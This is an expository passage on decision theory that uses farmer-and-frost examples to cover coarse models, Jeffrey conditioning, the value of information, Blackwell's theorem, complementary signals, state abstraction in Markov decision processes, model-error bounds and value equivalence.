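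A defender of the theory could reply that people naturally see the million as a sure gain, and that agents may decide how much detail to consider. Thoma and Weisberg object that the theory's advice would then depend on how someone happened to frame the problem. The agent would have to treat illness as irrelevant to the value of a million dollars in this choice and relevant in the next. They also argue that if agents leave out detail to save time and effort, ordinary expected utility is the better shortcut. Buchak herself notes that, on plausible assumptions, the two rules recommend nearly the same choices in the grand world, and ordinary expected utility gives the same advice in a small world as in the grand one.

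Thoma and Weisberg also consider the reply that a million dollars protects its owner from later misfortunes, so the curves for richer lives should be narrower. With standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, B still wins, though only by 0.945 to 0.944. Some other combinations recover the usual preferences, but they require specific values and a high level of caution. Even then, the theory would favour A because money makes the rest of life safer, whereas A is supposed to appeal because the million itself is certain. Thoma and Weisberg admit that other risk functions, or more realistic curves, might do better.

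### Updating beliefs about cells

Even with a partition-invariant rule, new evidence can make a cell's average wrong. When an agent learns something for certain, the standard Bayesian method is to rule out the worlds that conflict with it and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Jeffrey extended this method to evidence that leaves the agent unsure. For instance, a farmer who glimpses a thermometer in poor light may raise the probability of frost from 0.4 to 0.6. *Jeffrey conditioning* then gives the new probability of any other claim *A*:

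new P(*A*) = sum over all cells *E* of old P(*A* given *E*) × new P(*E*)

This is correct only if the evidence leaves the probability of *A* given each cell unchanged, a condition called *rigidity*. In other words, the evidence may shift probability between cells, but the worlds inside each cell must keep the same relative probabilities.

If the glimpse of the thermometer is rigid, hard frosts are still a quarter of all frosts, and the average damage is still 21.5. Leaving the crop uncovered now has an expected utility of 0.6 × (−21.5) = −12.9, so the farmer should cover it. The farmer can work this out by updating only the probability of frost, without considering light and hard frosts separately.

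Other evidence isn't rigid. Suppose the farmer is deciding whether to sow early, and divides the possible springs into mild and cold. A mild spring is equally likely to be wet, which makes early sowing better by 10, or dry, which makes it worse by 10, so the average advantage of sowing early in a mild spring is 0. A rainfall forecast then changes the odds of wet to dry in a mild spring to 9 to 1, without changing the probability of a mild spring. The average advantage in a mild spring is now 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, but the coarse model still puts it at 0 because it doesn't distinguish wet springs from dry ones.

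Suppose a mild spring has a probability of 0.8, and sowing early in a cold one is worse by 5. The coarse model, which was perfectly accurate before the forecast arrived, gives early sowing an overall advantage of 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 5 = −1, so the farmer sows late. Given the forecast, the true advantage is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 5 = 5.4, which is the farmer's regret.

This can't happen if early sowing has the same advantage in every world in the cell, because the average advantage then stays the same however the probabilities within the cell change. But even when payoffs are uniform within each cell, an agent can miscalculate the probabilities of the cells themselves. Suppose the probability of frost is 0.1, and the farmer has an alarm that is meant to sound when and only when frost is coming. The alarm has a 0.5 probability of being faulty, in which case it sounds whatever the weather. It therefore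 always sounds before a frost, and sounds with probability 0.5 when no frost is coming. When it sounds, the probability of frost rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.18, which is still below the threshold of 0.2 for covering the crop against hard frosts.

Then the alarm sounds again. A faulty alarm would certainly sound again, and so would a working one if frost is coming, so the second alarm gives the farmer no new information. But a farmer whose only cells are "frost" and "no frost" may apply the same 0.5 again, reach a frost probability of about 0.31, and cover the crop unnecessarily. The fault, like a clear sky, matters only as evidence about whether frost is coming.

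An agent can safely discard the finer model if, within each cell, every world has the same payoff differences between acts and gives each possible series of observations the same probability. Few cells in ordinary use are that uniform. Most coarse models work because the evidence is roughly rigid, meaning that it barely changes the relative probabilities of worlds within a cell, but an agent can't check this without the finer model.

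### Does Bayesian theory hold only in small worlds?

The economist Ken Binmore thinks this kind of difficulty limits Bayesian decision theory as a whole. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compares it to Euclid's geometry, which works well for a triangle drawn in a field but fails for one that covers a large part of the Earth. In his view, Savage's theory is sound only in a small world, where the agent can consider in advance what every possible piece of information would imply. (Binmore uses "small world" for a kind of situation, whereas Savage defined it as a simplified description.)

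Binmore starts from the fact that Savage's axioms require an agent's judgements to be consistent, but not accurate. He argues that consistency matters because an agent can use it to test its instincts. In his example, Alice asks herself what she would believe after each possible course of events. Her first answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them, trusting some more than others, until they fit together. Savage similarly revised his answers to the gambles after Allais pointed out that they were inconsistent.

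Once Alice has finished adjusting her beliefs, she can calculate them all from a single set of starting probabilities, called a *prior*, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. The rule then only saves her from having to remember each belief. Many Bayesians instead choose a prior first and calculate every later belief from it. Binmore objects that this skips the adjustments that made Alice's prior worth trusting.

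In a large world, Alice can't finish the work. Suppose *E* and *F* are two ways *B* could be true, and Alice thinks *E* is more likely than *F*. If she then learns that *B* is true, by Bayes' rule she must still think *E* is more likely. Binmore agrees if Alice has already thought through what *B* would mean. If she hasn't, perhaps because *B* seemed too unlikely to be worth the effort, learning that it is true gives her a reason to think again, and she may reasonably reverse her judgement. Her new beliefs then violate rigidity, because the odds of *E* against *F* have changed.

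In these cases, Binmore suggests replacing exact probabilities with upper and lower ones. For example, suppose an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, and of drawing another colour, 2/3. If Alice has beliefs only about those two cells, the probability of white could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Binmore would evaluate a bet on white using some average of the two limits. The farmer could treat wet and dry springs the same way, but if the farmer has no idea of the odds between them, the overall advantage of sowing early could be anywhere from −9 to 7.

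Binmore presents the restriction to small worlds as Savage's own, here and in the earlier *Making decisions in large worlds*. Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, also reads Savage as denying that the theory applies in complex environments. That reading is stronger than what Savage wrote. Binmore quotes the phrase "utterly ridiculous", which Savage used about planning one's whole life in complete detail, and his reason was that no human could do it. Savage also wrote that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. His text supports the claim that people can't carry out the theory in full, but not the claim that someone who could would choose badly by following it.

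Others share Binmore's doubts. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, argue that the words "rational" and "optimal" can be counterproductive in large worlds because the relevant features of a problem there are uncertain or disputed. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, identifies three kinds of uncertainty that don't fit Savage's small worlds. An agent may be unable to settle on one set of probabilities, to say what an act would lead to in each world, or to list all the worlds.

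The philosopher Simon Huttegger offers a partial reply in *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds* (2017). He argues that an agent with an incomplete picture can still apply Bayesian methods to the information it has, and develops the idea for two learning rules. In *Large Worlds*, a chapter of *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017), he notes that reinforcement learning, in which an agent comes to favour actions that have led to good outcomes, requires a list of actions and outcomes but no list of possible worlds. He argues in the book that simple learners and ideally rational ones differ mainly in the type of information they use, and much less in their basic principles.

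This answers Binmore's suggestion that a prior is worth little until the agent has thought everything through. Binmore doesn't object to Bayesian statistics when similar priors have worked well on similar problems, so he and Huttegger are fairly close on practical matters. Huttegger also concedes that a rule that is rational given the available information may not be rational in a larger context. For example, the farmer who ignores the rainfall forecast has consistent and correct beliefs about mild and cold springs, but is still making a mistake by sowing late.

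## How much a finer distinction is worth

The farmer who believes that frost has a probability of 0.3 every night could distinguish overcast evenings from clear ones and leave the crop uncovered when it is overcast. This would save an average of 5 per overcast evening. Half of all evenings are overcast, so the distinction is worth an average of 2.5 a night.

This gain is the *value of information*, the amount by which learning something before choosing raises expected utility. For a source that can give several results, such as "clear" and "overcast", it is:

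value = [sum over all results *e* of P(*e*) × EU(best act given *e*)] − EU(best act without the source)

On a night when frost has a probability of 0.15, the farmer without more information should leave the crop uncovered, for an expected loss of 0.15 × 50 = 7.5. A farmer who knew for certain whether frost was coming would cover the crop only on frosty nights, for an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 7.5 − 1.5 = 6.

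Real sources make mistakes. An alarm might sound before 80% of frosts, but also on 10% of nights without frost. It sounds with probability 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.205. When it sounds, the probability of frost is 0.12/0.205, or about 0.59, and the farmer should cover the crop. When it is silent, the probability is about 0.04, and the farmer should not. The farmer pays 10 whenever the alarm sounds and loses 50 on the 3% of nights when frost comes without warning. The expected loss is therefore 0.205 × 10 + 0.03 × 50 = 3.55, which makes the alarm worth 3.95.

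The engineer Ronald Howard imagined buying perfect knowledge from a clairvoyant in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which appears in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). The most that perfect knowledge is worth paying for is also the upper limit for any imperfect source, so no frost forecast can be worth more than 6 to this farmer tonight.

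### Why free information never lowers expected utility

The farmer can always ignore the alarm, so it is hard to see how having one could hurt. The statistician I. J. Good turned this thought into a short proof in 1967. The expected utility of any act *a* is an average over the results the agent might get:

EU(*a*) = sum over all results *e* of P(*e*) × EU(*a* given *e*)

An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result. Given that result, the chosen act is at least as good as any fixed act *a*, so on average looking first is at least as good as choosing *a* without looking. This is true even if *a* is the best act to choose without looking. Schwarz makes the same point in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* by noting that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The gain is zero if a single act is best whatever the result, and positive otherwise.

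Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that several people had already found versions of the answer, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note, Hosiasson in 1931 and Savage in 1954. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents whose evidence leaves them uncertain and who therefore update by Jeffrey conditioning.

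The proof assumes that the information is free, that the agent will update correctly and then choose the best act, and that learning has no effect on what the acts lead to. Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who prefers the novel for its suspense. Reading a plot summary first would spoil the novel, so the reader does better to choose without it. (One could say that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one, but then the reader no longer has the same options after looking, and the proof still doesn't apply.)

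If you follow causal decision theory, free evidence can lower your expected payoff. Suppose a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in it. Someone who saw this offers you a note naming the box with the money, and you think the note is 90% likely to be right. If you don't read it, you get the dollar. If you do, causal decision theory tells you to take the box it names, so your expected payoff falls to $0.90. The farmer can safely look at a free thermometer because frost doesn't depend on how the farmer would choose, whereas the money's location depends on how you would choose without the note.

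A more common danger is that the theorem uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. The farmer in the earlier example didn't allow for a stuck alarm, and so treated its second ring as further evidence of frost and covered the crop at a cost of 10, when leaving it uncovered had an expected loss of 9.1. The second ring was free and the farmer expected it to be useful, but would have done better without it.

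### Uncertainty that doesn't affect the choice

Engineers measure uncertainty in *bits*. The uncertainty about a set of possibilities, called its entropy, is:

entropy = −(sum over all possibilities of *p* × log₂ *p*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and frost with a probability of 0.15 has an entropy of 0.61 bits. By this measure, the farmer is more uncertain about a coin toss in the next village than about the frost, but finding out whether there will be frost is worth 6, while finding out how the coin landed is worth nothing.

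Howard objected to measuring information by probabilities alone. Under such a measure, if losing all your assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either event carries the same amount of information. An agent needs to reduce its *decision-relevant uncertainty*, the uncertainty whose resolution could change which action is best.

The two measures can peak at different probabilities even for a single event. The farmer is most uncertain about frost when its probability is 0.5, but perfect knowledge is worth most at 0.2, where the farmer is indifferent between covering the crop and leaving it uncovered.

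| Probability of frost | Uncertainty (bits) | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.61 | 6 | 3.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 4 | 0 |

At a probability of 0.6, the alarm is still informative, because the probability of frost drops to 0.25 if the alarm doesn't sound. But 0.25 is above the threshold, so the farmer covers the crop either way. Marschak called such sources useless, and distinguished them from sources whose results are unrelated to the world, which are worthless to everyone. A useless source may become valuable if the agent's beliefs or payoffs change.

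In an example from Howard, a company is bidding for a contract without knowing its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, though its range is only twice as wide. A company that knows the rival bid can win the contract whenever it wants to, at the highest price that will still win. If it knows only its own cost, it can choose a better price but still can't be sure that price will win.

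### When one source is better for every decision

The alarm's value depends on the farmer's probabilities and payoffs. The statistician David Blackwell found the exact condition under which one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision.

Suppose a neighbour listens to the alarm for the farmer. When it sounds, the neighbour passes on the warning. When it is silent, the neighbour tosses a coin and warns the farmer anyway if it lands heads. These reports are a *garbling* of the alarm, meaning that someone could produce them by adding noise to the alarm's signals, without looking at the weather. The neighbour warns the farmer of 90% of frosts, compared with 80% for the alarm, but also gives warnings on 55% of nights without frost.

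*Blackwell's theorem* says that one source of information is at least as good as another about the same set of worlds, for every decision problem, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. One direction is easy to prove, as Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues explain in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (2017). A farmer with the alarm could toss the coin without the neighbour, and so could do anything that the neighbour's reports make possible. The other direction is much harder to prove. It implies that if neither source is a garbling of the other, each is strictly better for some decision problem. Blackwell proved this for two possible worlds in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and for the general case two years later.

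Merging the cells of a partition is a garbling without noise, so learning the true cell of a finer partition is at least as good for every decision as learning the true cell of a coarser one. Marschak shows that one noiseless source is at least as good as another for every decision only if its partition is at least as fine. The cook can partition the dozen eggs by the number of rotten ones or by whether the brown one is rotten. Neither partition is finer than the other, so they have no overall ranking. Someone baking a cake with six eggs would rather know the number, while someone about to boil the brown egg would rather know whether it is rotten.

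Noisy sources often can't be ranked either. For example, an alarm more sensitive than the original sounds before 95% of frosts, but also on 30% of nights without frost. The probability of frost is again 0.15, and a second farmer would lose 200 if a frost hit the crop.

| | Original alarm | Sensitive alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nights on which it is right | 88.5% | 73.75% |
| Expected loss if frost does 50 of damage | 3.55 | 4.35 |
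| Expected loss if frost does 200 of damage | 8.05 | 5.48 |

The original alarm is right more often and is better for the first farmer. But the second farmer should choose the sensitive alarm, because an unexpected frost would be so expensive. To choose between the alarms, we need to know what decision the farmer faces, as well as which alarm is more accurate.

According to Marschak, one yes/no source about a yes/no question is at least as good as another for every decision only if its "yes" and its "no" are both at least as strong evidence as the other's. Neither frost alarm meets this condition. The original alarm is 8 times as likely to sound when frost is coming as when it isn't, compared with about 3 times for the sensitive alarm. But the sensitive alarm is 14 times as likely to stay silent when frost isn't coming as when it is, compared with 4.5 times for the original alarm.

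When there are three or more possible worlds to tell apart, one yes/no alarm is rarely better than another for every decision. A frost alarm may have a different chance of sounding before a hard frost, before a light frost, and when no frost is coming. Garbling the alarm changes all three chances by the same linear rule, which keeps the gaps between them in proportion. One informative yes/no alarm can therefore be better than another for every decision only if the gaps are in exactly the same proportion for both, which would be a coincidence for two alarms of different design.

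The number of bits a source provides doesn't determine how useful it is either. Rauh and colleagues describe a world with three possible values, 0, 1 and 2, whose probabilities are 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The agent bets on 1 or 2 and receives a payoff of 1 if it is right and nothing otherwise, so it can't win when the value is 0. One source provides 0.31 bits of information about the value and another provides 0.66. The agent wins with probability 1/2 using the first source but only 3/8 using the second, which is no better than betting on 1 with no information. Much of what the second source reveals is whether the value is 0, which doesn't help the agent choose between its bets.

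### Facts that are valuable only together

An agent that checks variables one at a time, and leaves out of its model those that are worth nothing alone, can discard variables that are valuable together. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and offers a prize for guessing whether they match. A guesser who sees neither coin wins half the time. Seeing one coin doesn't improve those odds, because the other is equally likely to match it or not. Seeing both guarantees a win, so the two coins together are worth half the prize, but an agent that tested each separately would discard both.

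*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) considers the same situation with two experts who each see one signal, and measures a signal's value by how much it reduces squared error. Each signal is worth 0 alone, but together they are worth 1/4. Signals that make each other more valuable, as these do, are called *complements*, and signals that make each other less valuable are called *substitutes*. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives examples from forecasting rain. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each is probably worth less once you have the other. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is only loosely related to either one but closely related to the gap between them.

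Howard's bidding example is a milder case. Knowing the company's cost is worth 1/96 and knowing the rival bid is worth 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum. A company that knows only the rival bid sometimes wins a contract that costs more than it pays. If it also knows its own cost, it can avoid those contracts.

A source that can't change the decision alone may still be worth consulting. *All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that consulting such a source never lowers the expected value of consulting another one afterwards, and can raise it. In the paper's example there are three worlds, and the agent initially favours a safe action that suits the third. The first source helps to identify the first world, but its evidence is too weak to change the choice, so alone it is worth 0. The second source helps to identify the second world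 and is worth about 0.068 alone. If the agent consults the first source beforehand, the value of the second rises to about 0.085. This is because the first source usually makes the first world less likely, which leaves the agent deciding between the second and third worlds, and the second source helps to tell those apart.

Two sources can be substitutes only if the first can push the agent's beliefs across a threshold where the best action changes. When the starting beliefs are instead evenly balanced between the first two worlds, Shah and colleagues find that each source alone is worth 2.5. After the agent has consulted one, the other adds only about 0.09, because both inform the same choice between two actions. But crossing a threshold isn't enough to make sources substitutes. At some starting beliefs between these extremes, each source alone would change the choice, yet consulting one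 still makes the other more valuable.

Complements make it hard to choose which facts to learn. If an agent can observe only a few signals and they are all substitutes, Chen and Waggoner show that an efficient method can find a set worth at least 63% of the best one. In general, no method can guarantee any fixed share of the best value without evaluating an enormous number of combinations, even if every signal is an independent fair coin. For example, suppose an agent wins a prize for guessing whether twelve particular coins out of a thousand show an even number of heads. Seeing any eleven of the twelve doesn't improve its guess, so an agent that doesn't know which coins matter gets no hint that it has almost found the right set.

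### Can a more accurate model be worse?

The forum post *More accurate models can be worse* argues that a model can contain more information and still be less useful. In its example, a hungry tourist has a map of a city's restaurants and sights. A villain swaps the map for a long book that records who lives in every house. The book contains far more information about the city, but it doesn't tell the tourist where to eat.

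The post's second example is meant to show that a model with more information can be worse for most goals. The villain locks the tourist in a room whose door has a password, and a wrong guess is fatal. The villain then offers to trade the tourist's book about the city for a library about the room's lethal machinery, and the desperate tourist accepts, but the password was in the book. Almost any goal requires getting out of the room alive, so the book was more useful than the library for nearly all of them.

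Neither example contradicts Good's theorem, which compares having information with not having it. The tourist gives up one source to get another, and neither source is a garbling of the other, so by Blackwell's theorem each is better for some decision. The post adds a warning about how people build artificial agents. Developers often train a model to predict the world, then train a separate part of the system to choose actions using that model. If training rewards the model for the total amount it predicts correctly, the model may improve its score by learning the equivalent of who lives where.

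One reader replied that accuracy has to mean the share of some set of questions that a model answers correctly, so no model is the most accurate in the abstract. For the reader, the natural set is the questions the agent will ask when deciding what to do, and by that standard the tourist's book is inaccurate. The poster answered that developers measure accuracy on a fixed collection of examples, and that a model which hasn't reached the best possible score may have learned the wrong things first. Both points seem right, since the reader is describing what accuracy should mean for an agent and the poster is describing what developers usually measure.

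Other replies proposed that the agent pay more attention to whatever is surprising or comes just before a reward. The poster agreed this would help, but objected that it would favour information the agent can already connect with its goals over information that turns out to be useful later. The two coins are an example, since neither appears connected with the prize until the agent considers both.

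Another reply describes a case where nobody gives up any information. When someone queries a database, a program called an optimiser compares several ways of finding the answer. It uses statistics about the data to estimate the computing resources each would need, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. More detailed statistics usually improve its choice, but occasionally make it worse.

This can happen when two errors cancel out. Suppose frost has a probability of 0.25 and would do 50 of damage, but the farmer believes the probability is 0.125 and the damage would be 100. The farmer correctly expects to lose 12.5 by leaving the crop uncovered, and rightly covers it. Then the farmer learns the true damage but not the true probability. The expected loss now appears to be only 6.25, so the farmer leaves the crop uncovered, with a regret of 2.5.

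## What a model must get right when decisions come in sequence

Covering a crop for one night doesn't change what a farmer can do later, but other actions do. Suppose the farmer protects fruit trees with sprinklers that draw water from a tank. Tonight is mild, but tomorrow night frost has a probability of 0.4 and would do 50 of damage to unprotected trees. A full tank would prevent all of the damage. The farmer must decide tonight whether to order a delivery of water for 3, payable even if the tank turns out to be full.

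| | Tank full | Tank empty |
|---|---|---|
| Order water | −3 | −3 |
| Wait | 0 | −20 |

Tonight, ordering costs 3 and waiting costs nothing, whatever is in the tank. A farmer who looked only at tonight's payoffs would therefore merge "full" and "empty" and have to treat them alike, even though they lead to different outcomes later. Always ordering wastes 3 when the tank is full, and never ordering has a regret of 17 when it is empty.

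### Markov decision processes

The standard description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. It has five parts:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- the reward for taking each action in each state
- the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state
- a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. "Markov" means that the rewards and the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still affects them, such as whether someone has emptied the tank.

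A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in each state. Its *value function* gives the expected total of discounted rewards from each state onwards, if the agent follows the policy. For a policy π that takes action *a* in state *s*:

v(*s*) = reward(*s*, *a*) + γ × [sum over next states *s′* of P(*s′* given *s*, *a*) × v(*s′*)]

In the tank example, with no discounting, an empty tank has a value of −20 under the policy of always waiting and −3 under the policy of ordering water when the tank is empty.

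In principle, Marschak's rule for merging worlds still applies if we treat each policy as a single act and each complete course of events as a world. But even two actions and 20 states give more than a million policies, so the table would be too big to draw up. Merging states is more practical.

### Five grades of state abstraction

A *state abstraction* is a rule that treats several states as one for planning or learning. In a 2006 paper, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the many proposed rules into five grades, according to what merged states must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a later paper (Walsh, Li and Littman), restates the grades and what each one allows.

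| What merged states must share | Planning with the merged states | Q-learning with the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The reward for every action and the probability of moving to each cell | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| 2. The value of every action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| 3. The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
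| 4. A best action and its value | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy, though its estimates may never settle |
| 5. A best action | Can fail | Can fail |

*Q-learning* is a method for agents that don't know the probabilities. The agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

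Suppose one market pays the farmer 9 at once for a load of fruit, while another pays 10 tomorrow. With γ at 0.9, both sales are worth 9. The first grade separates the markets because their rewards differ, but the second can merge them if nothing else is different. The third can also merge two markets if the road home from one passes a bog that a sensible driver would avoid, because it assumes good choices later. The fourth ignores even the immediate results of bad choices, so it merges two markets that pay the same but charge different fees for staying overnight, as long as selling and leaving is best at both.

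The fifth grade can fail because it leaves out how good the best action is. Suppose a load sells for 4 at a near market and 10 at a far one, and the fuel costs 1 to the near market and 2 to the far one. The best action at either market is to sell, so the fifth grade merges them into a single state, "at market". Both roads then appear to lead to the same state, with the same value, so the farmer takes the near road to save 1 on fuel and makes 3 instead of 8. The merged description is enough for someone already at a market, but the farmer can't use it to choose which market to drive to.

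The best policy in this example is to take the far road and then sell, which is easy to state in terms of the merged states. A farmer who tried both roads and compared the earnings would find this policy. Walsh and colleagues note that methods like this, which search directly among policies, may still work with the fifth grade.

The looser grades can greatly reduce the number of states an agent has to consider. Walsh and colleagues describe an agent that moves around a small grid. Each state also has a colour and a counter, each with *d* possible settings. One action advances the counter for a penalty of 1, and another advances the colour for a penalty of 1 to *d*, depending on the current colour. Neither action is ever worth taking. The third grade must keep the colour because it affects the penalty for an action. The fourth keeps only the agent's position, so if *d* is 100, it merges 10,000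 combinations of colour and counter into one. The fifth keeps only one of the position's two coordinates, but an agent that plans with that coordinate alone ends up with a worse policy.

To apply the third, fourth or fifth grade exactly, the agent must already know which actions are best, which is what it is trying to find out. Walsh and colleagues suggest solving a few small problems in full, noting which variables mattered in any of them, and ignoring the rest in larger problems of the same type. They warn that this may leave out a necessary variable if the agent has solved too few examples or the new problem is unusual. Earlier, Jong and Stone (2005) proposed a similar method for the fifth grade in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, using statistical tests to detect which variables are irrelevant to the best policy.

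An agent can also start with too few states and split them. McCallum (1993), in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, studied agents that can't see everything relevant at once, such as a robot in one of two identical-looking corridors. The robot needs to remember how it got there, but not everything it has seen. McCallum's agent splits a state only if a statistical test shows that the split helps it predict reward. He called distinctions that pass this test *utile distinctions*. The agent ends up with as much memory as the task needs, which is often much less than it would need to model everything it could perceive. Walsh and colleagues place the method in the fourth grade. If the agent tests distinctions one at a time, however, it will miss those that are valuable only together, such as which side each coin shows when someone has to match two coins.

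Few real states are exactly alike in any of these ways, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies merging states that are only similar. If the states in each cell differ by at most ε in the optimal value of any action, an agent that plans with the merged states loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the error in each value feeds into the values of earlier states, and the other because the agent may choose slightly wrong actions repeatedly. When γ is 0.9, the limit is 200ε. This is a worst case, but it shows why a difference too small to matter in one decision can matter in a long series of them.

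### How small errors grow over a long plan

Errors in a model's transition probabilities build up in a similar way. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most 0.01. Each step is another chance for the real sequence of states to diverge from the predicted one. In the worst case, the probability that the two still agree after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% after ten steps and 37% after a hundred.

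The standard bound on the resulting error in value follows from this. Let ε be the largest error in the probabilities for one step, let *H* be the number of steps in the plan, and let each reward be between 0 and *R*. By the time the agent has made *t* moves, the chance that events have departed from the prediction is at most *t*ε, so the model misjudges the next expected reward by at most *t*ε*R*. Adding these up over the whole plan gives:

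error in a policy's value ≤ ε*R* × *H*(*H* − 1)/2

The limit grows roughly with the square of the horizon. With ε at 0.01, it is 0.45*R* for a ten-step plan, or 4.5% of the largest possible total, and 49.5*R* for a hundred-step plan, or about half the largest possible total. With discounting instead of a fixed end, the limit is γε*R*/(1 − γ)². The regret from following the policy that looks best can be twice the error in value, because the model may overestimate that policy's value and underestimate the value of the best one.

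This bound assumes that nothing ever corrects the prediction, but in practice something often does. A farmer may have badly misjudged how much water the trees would use in spring, but after a week of heavy rain the tank is full either way, and the earlier mistake no longer affects the prediction.

When a model predicts a quantity such as a position, its errors can build up or fade. Suppose each prediction adds a new error of 1 centimetre, and the system multiplies any existing error by *L* at each step.

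| | *L* | Error after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| A ball settling at the bottom of a bowl | 0.5 | Just under 2 cm |
| A robot rolling across a flat floor | 1 | 10 cm |
| A pole tipping away from vertical | 2 | 1,023 cm |

The same one-step accuracy is more than enough for the ball but useless for the pole. The robot or the pole's controller can replan from a new observation after each step. This stops old errors from building up, although each new plan still depends on predictions about the steps ahead.

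### Errors in places the agent never goes

The bound treats an error in any state as equally serious. An exact formula shows which ones count. Suppose the model has the rewards right and only the transition probabilities wrong. For any policy:

true value − model's value = sum over steps *t* = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ⁺¹ × (average gap at step *t*)

The gap in a state is the difference between two averages of the next state's value, one using the true probabilities and the other using the model's. Both averages use the values that the model assigns to the next states. The average gap at step *t* covers only the states that the policy actually reaches at that step, weighted by how likely it is to reach them, so errors about states it never reaches don't count, however large they are.

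Whether an error can cause regret depends on only two policies, the truly best one and the one that looks best in the model. If neither would take the agent to a state in the real environment, errors there cause no regret.

For example, a farmer can drive to market along a valley in 3 hours or over a mountain pass in 5. If the farmer's map implies that the pass takes 9 hours, the 4-hour error is harmless, because the farmer takes the valley road anyway. If it implies 2 hours, the error is smaller, but the farmer takes the pass and arrives 2 hours later than by the valley road. An agent can therefore safely be too pessimistic about places it has no reason to visit, but not too optimistic.

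Pessimism about a place does harm when the best route goes through it. If the pass takes 2 hours but the map implies 4, the farmer wastes an hour on every trip. This mistake could last for years, since a farmer who always takes the valley road learns nothing about the pass. Excessive optimism is easier to discover, because the farmer will try the pass and find out how long it takes.

The formula also implies that the gap is zero if the model confuses next states that have the same value, because the average value stays the same. So a model can be wrong about where an action leads, even in states the agent visits all the time, and still assign the action the right value.

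### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) turns this second point into a rule for building models. Many planning methods start with a guess at each state's value and improve it by repeatedly recalculating it as the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. A model is *value equivalent* to the true environment, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if this calculation gives the same result in the model as in the environment for every policy and value function in the set.

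The size of the chosen sets determines how much the model has to get right. In an environment with 68 states and four actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 68 × 68 × 4 = 18,496 entries. To be right about one value function for every action in every state, the model must satisfy 272 equations. For ten value functions, it must satisfy 2,720. Many different tables satisfy the equations in either case. Each independent value function we add rules out more tables, and with 68 of them only the true probabilities remain.

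State abstraction fits into the framework of value equivalence. If an agent gives all the states in a cell the same value, it can't distinguish between two models that have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving between cells. Value equivalence also applies to agents that estimate values in other ways, such as with a neural network, which may not group states into clear cells.

The usual way to fit a model is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the model that makes the agent's observed transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues give an example where this leads to the wrong choice. There are three states, and the agent earns a reward of 1 each time it enters the first. It always returns to the first state from the second and third. In the first state, it has two actions, *a* and *b*. The agent can only represent models that give the first and third states equal probability.

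| | Action *a*: probability of moving to states 1, 2, 3 | Action *b*: probability of moving to states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

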